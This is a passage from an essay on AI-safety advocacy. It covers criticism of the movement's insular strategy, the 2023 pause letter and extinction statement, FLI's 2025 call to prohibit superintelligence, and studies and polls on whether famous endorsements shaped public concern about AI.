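*Big Picture AI Safety* asked its 17 specialists about the field's mistakes. Their main complaints were that the field relied too much on theoretical arguments and was too insular. Richard Ngo thought it had put too much effort into raising money and making deals in private. He said it was hard for outsiders to know how far to trust people's stated motives when their actions looked the same as a deliberate pursuit of power.

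Transformer made a similar case in 2026, arguing that advocates had talked to executives and officials but left the public to others. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, reported raising more than $75 million from investors and AI executives. One of its backers was Greg Brockman, whom Musk and Altman had recruited to OpenAI in 2015. By comparison, a San Francisco protest in March 2026 to stop the AI race drew a couple of hundred people at most.

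MIRI decided to cut back its public outreach in 2013, before it had any hope of Musk's money, so prominent recruits did not cause this neglect. But they probably made it easier to continue, because a group that can get a billionaire to speak to the president has less need to build a membership.

An earlier public campaign would probably not have achieved much, because in 2015 most people had never used anything like the machines Bostrom described. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, still opposes a mass movement. He fears that it would take up popular causes, such as bans on data centres, and drop the risk of extinction. He also thinks it could damage the advocates' two main assets, the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing allies for the campaign group Humans First, replied that Congress will pass laws on AI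 anyway, and that organised voters will determine what is in them.

McCoy is probably right about the timing. Leicht's strategy works best when few people care about an issue and experts can settle the details, which was true of AI in 2015 but no longer is. The advocates' mistake may have been to continue with it after ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI.

### From the pause letter to a call for prohibition

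FLI had already addressed a wider audience in its letter of March 2023. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and automate all the jobs, and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. They wanted laboratories to pause for six months and use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not. They cited the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles in support. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Bengio, Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no leading laboratory paused.

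Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio and Gates signed, and so did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. It was the first time the leaders of all three companies had jointly signed a warning about extinction. But the statement required nothing of them, so critics could easily dismiss it as publicity.

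In October 2025 FLI published a statement that was harder for executives to sign, because it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again. This time Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, joined them. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, a former chairman of America's Joint Chiefs of Staff and several religious leaders also signed. The total later passed 100,000, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

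The condition about the public partly answers Blue and Hogan, since FLI was now saying that experts alone should not decide. The signatories also lent a different kind of authority. Few people would consider Bannon or Prince Harry an expert on whether a machine can be controlled, but their signatures showed conservatives and followers of the royal family that the subject was not only for technologists. FLI could recruit them more easily because it no longer needed the companies' goodwill.

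### Do famous names change minds?

A proper test would show the same warning to two groups of people and tell only one of them that Musk or Hinton had endorsed it. Such experiments seem to be rare or missing for AI risk. The closest studies varied the message without varying who delivered it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children were the most likely to make people want to act, and warnings about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They also found little sign that the statements of 2023 had increased public interest in regulating AI. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until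 August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Searches are a crude measure, because people can worry about something without looking it up. Trippenbach and Scala also work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI risk, so they had a professional interest in finding which message works. But their results fit the election studies they cite, which since the 1940s have shown that voters are influenced mainly by talking to people in their own communities. That would limit what a distant celebrity can do.

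People do change their minds when they hear the argument at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) questioned 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Still, the newcomers were responding to a full talk, while most people who saw Musk's remark about a demon never heard the argument at length.

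### Where the public's concern came from

Americans were uneasy about AI before ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier surveys and finds that concern consistently outweighed excitement, although many people felt both equally. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in the summer of 2023. That increase came less than a year after ChatGPT's release and more than eight years after Musk, Hawking and Gates began warning people about AI.

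An NBC News poll cited by Transformer showed that by early 2026 voters viewed AI less favorably on balance than ICE, America's unpopular immigration enforcement agency. People say they worry mostly about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. Many also resent the billionaires who run the AI companies, so Musk and Altman may by now do the cause as much harm as good. In the surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but this share had held steady while other worries grew.

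The early endorsements therefore probably had little direct effect on how the public feels. They had more effect on who was ready to respond. FLI already knew the leading researchers and had run such campaigns before, so it could publish a letter within days of GPT-4's release. The letter prompted Yudkowsky to argue in *TIME* that a pause did not go far enough. John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore who says he knew nothing about AI at the time, read the article. He now runs a group that explains the risk of extinction to people like himself, and he thinks the way to reach them is to start with their worries about their children and the data centre next door.
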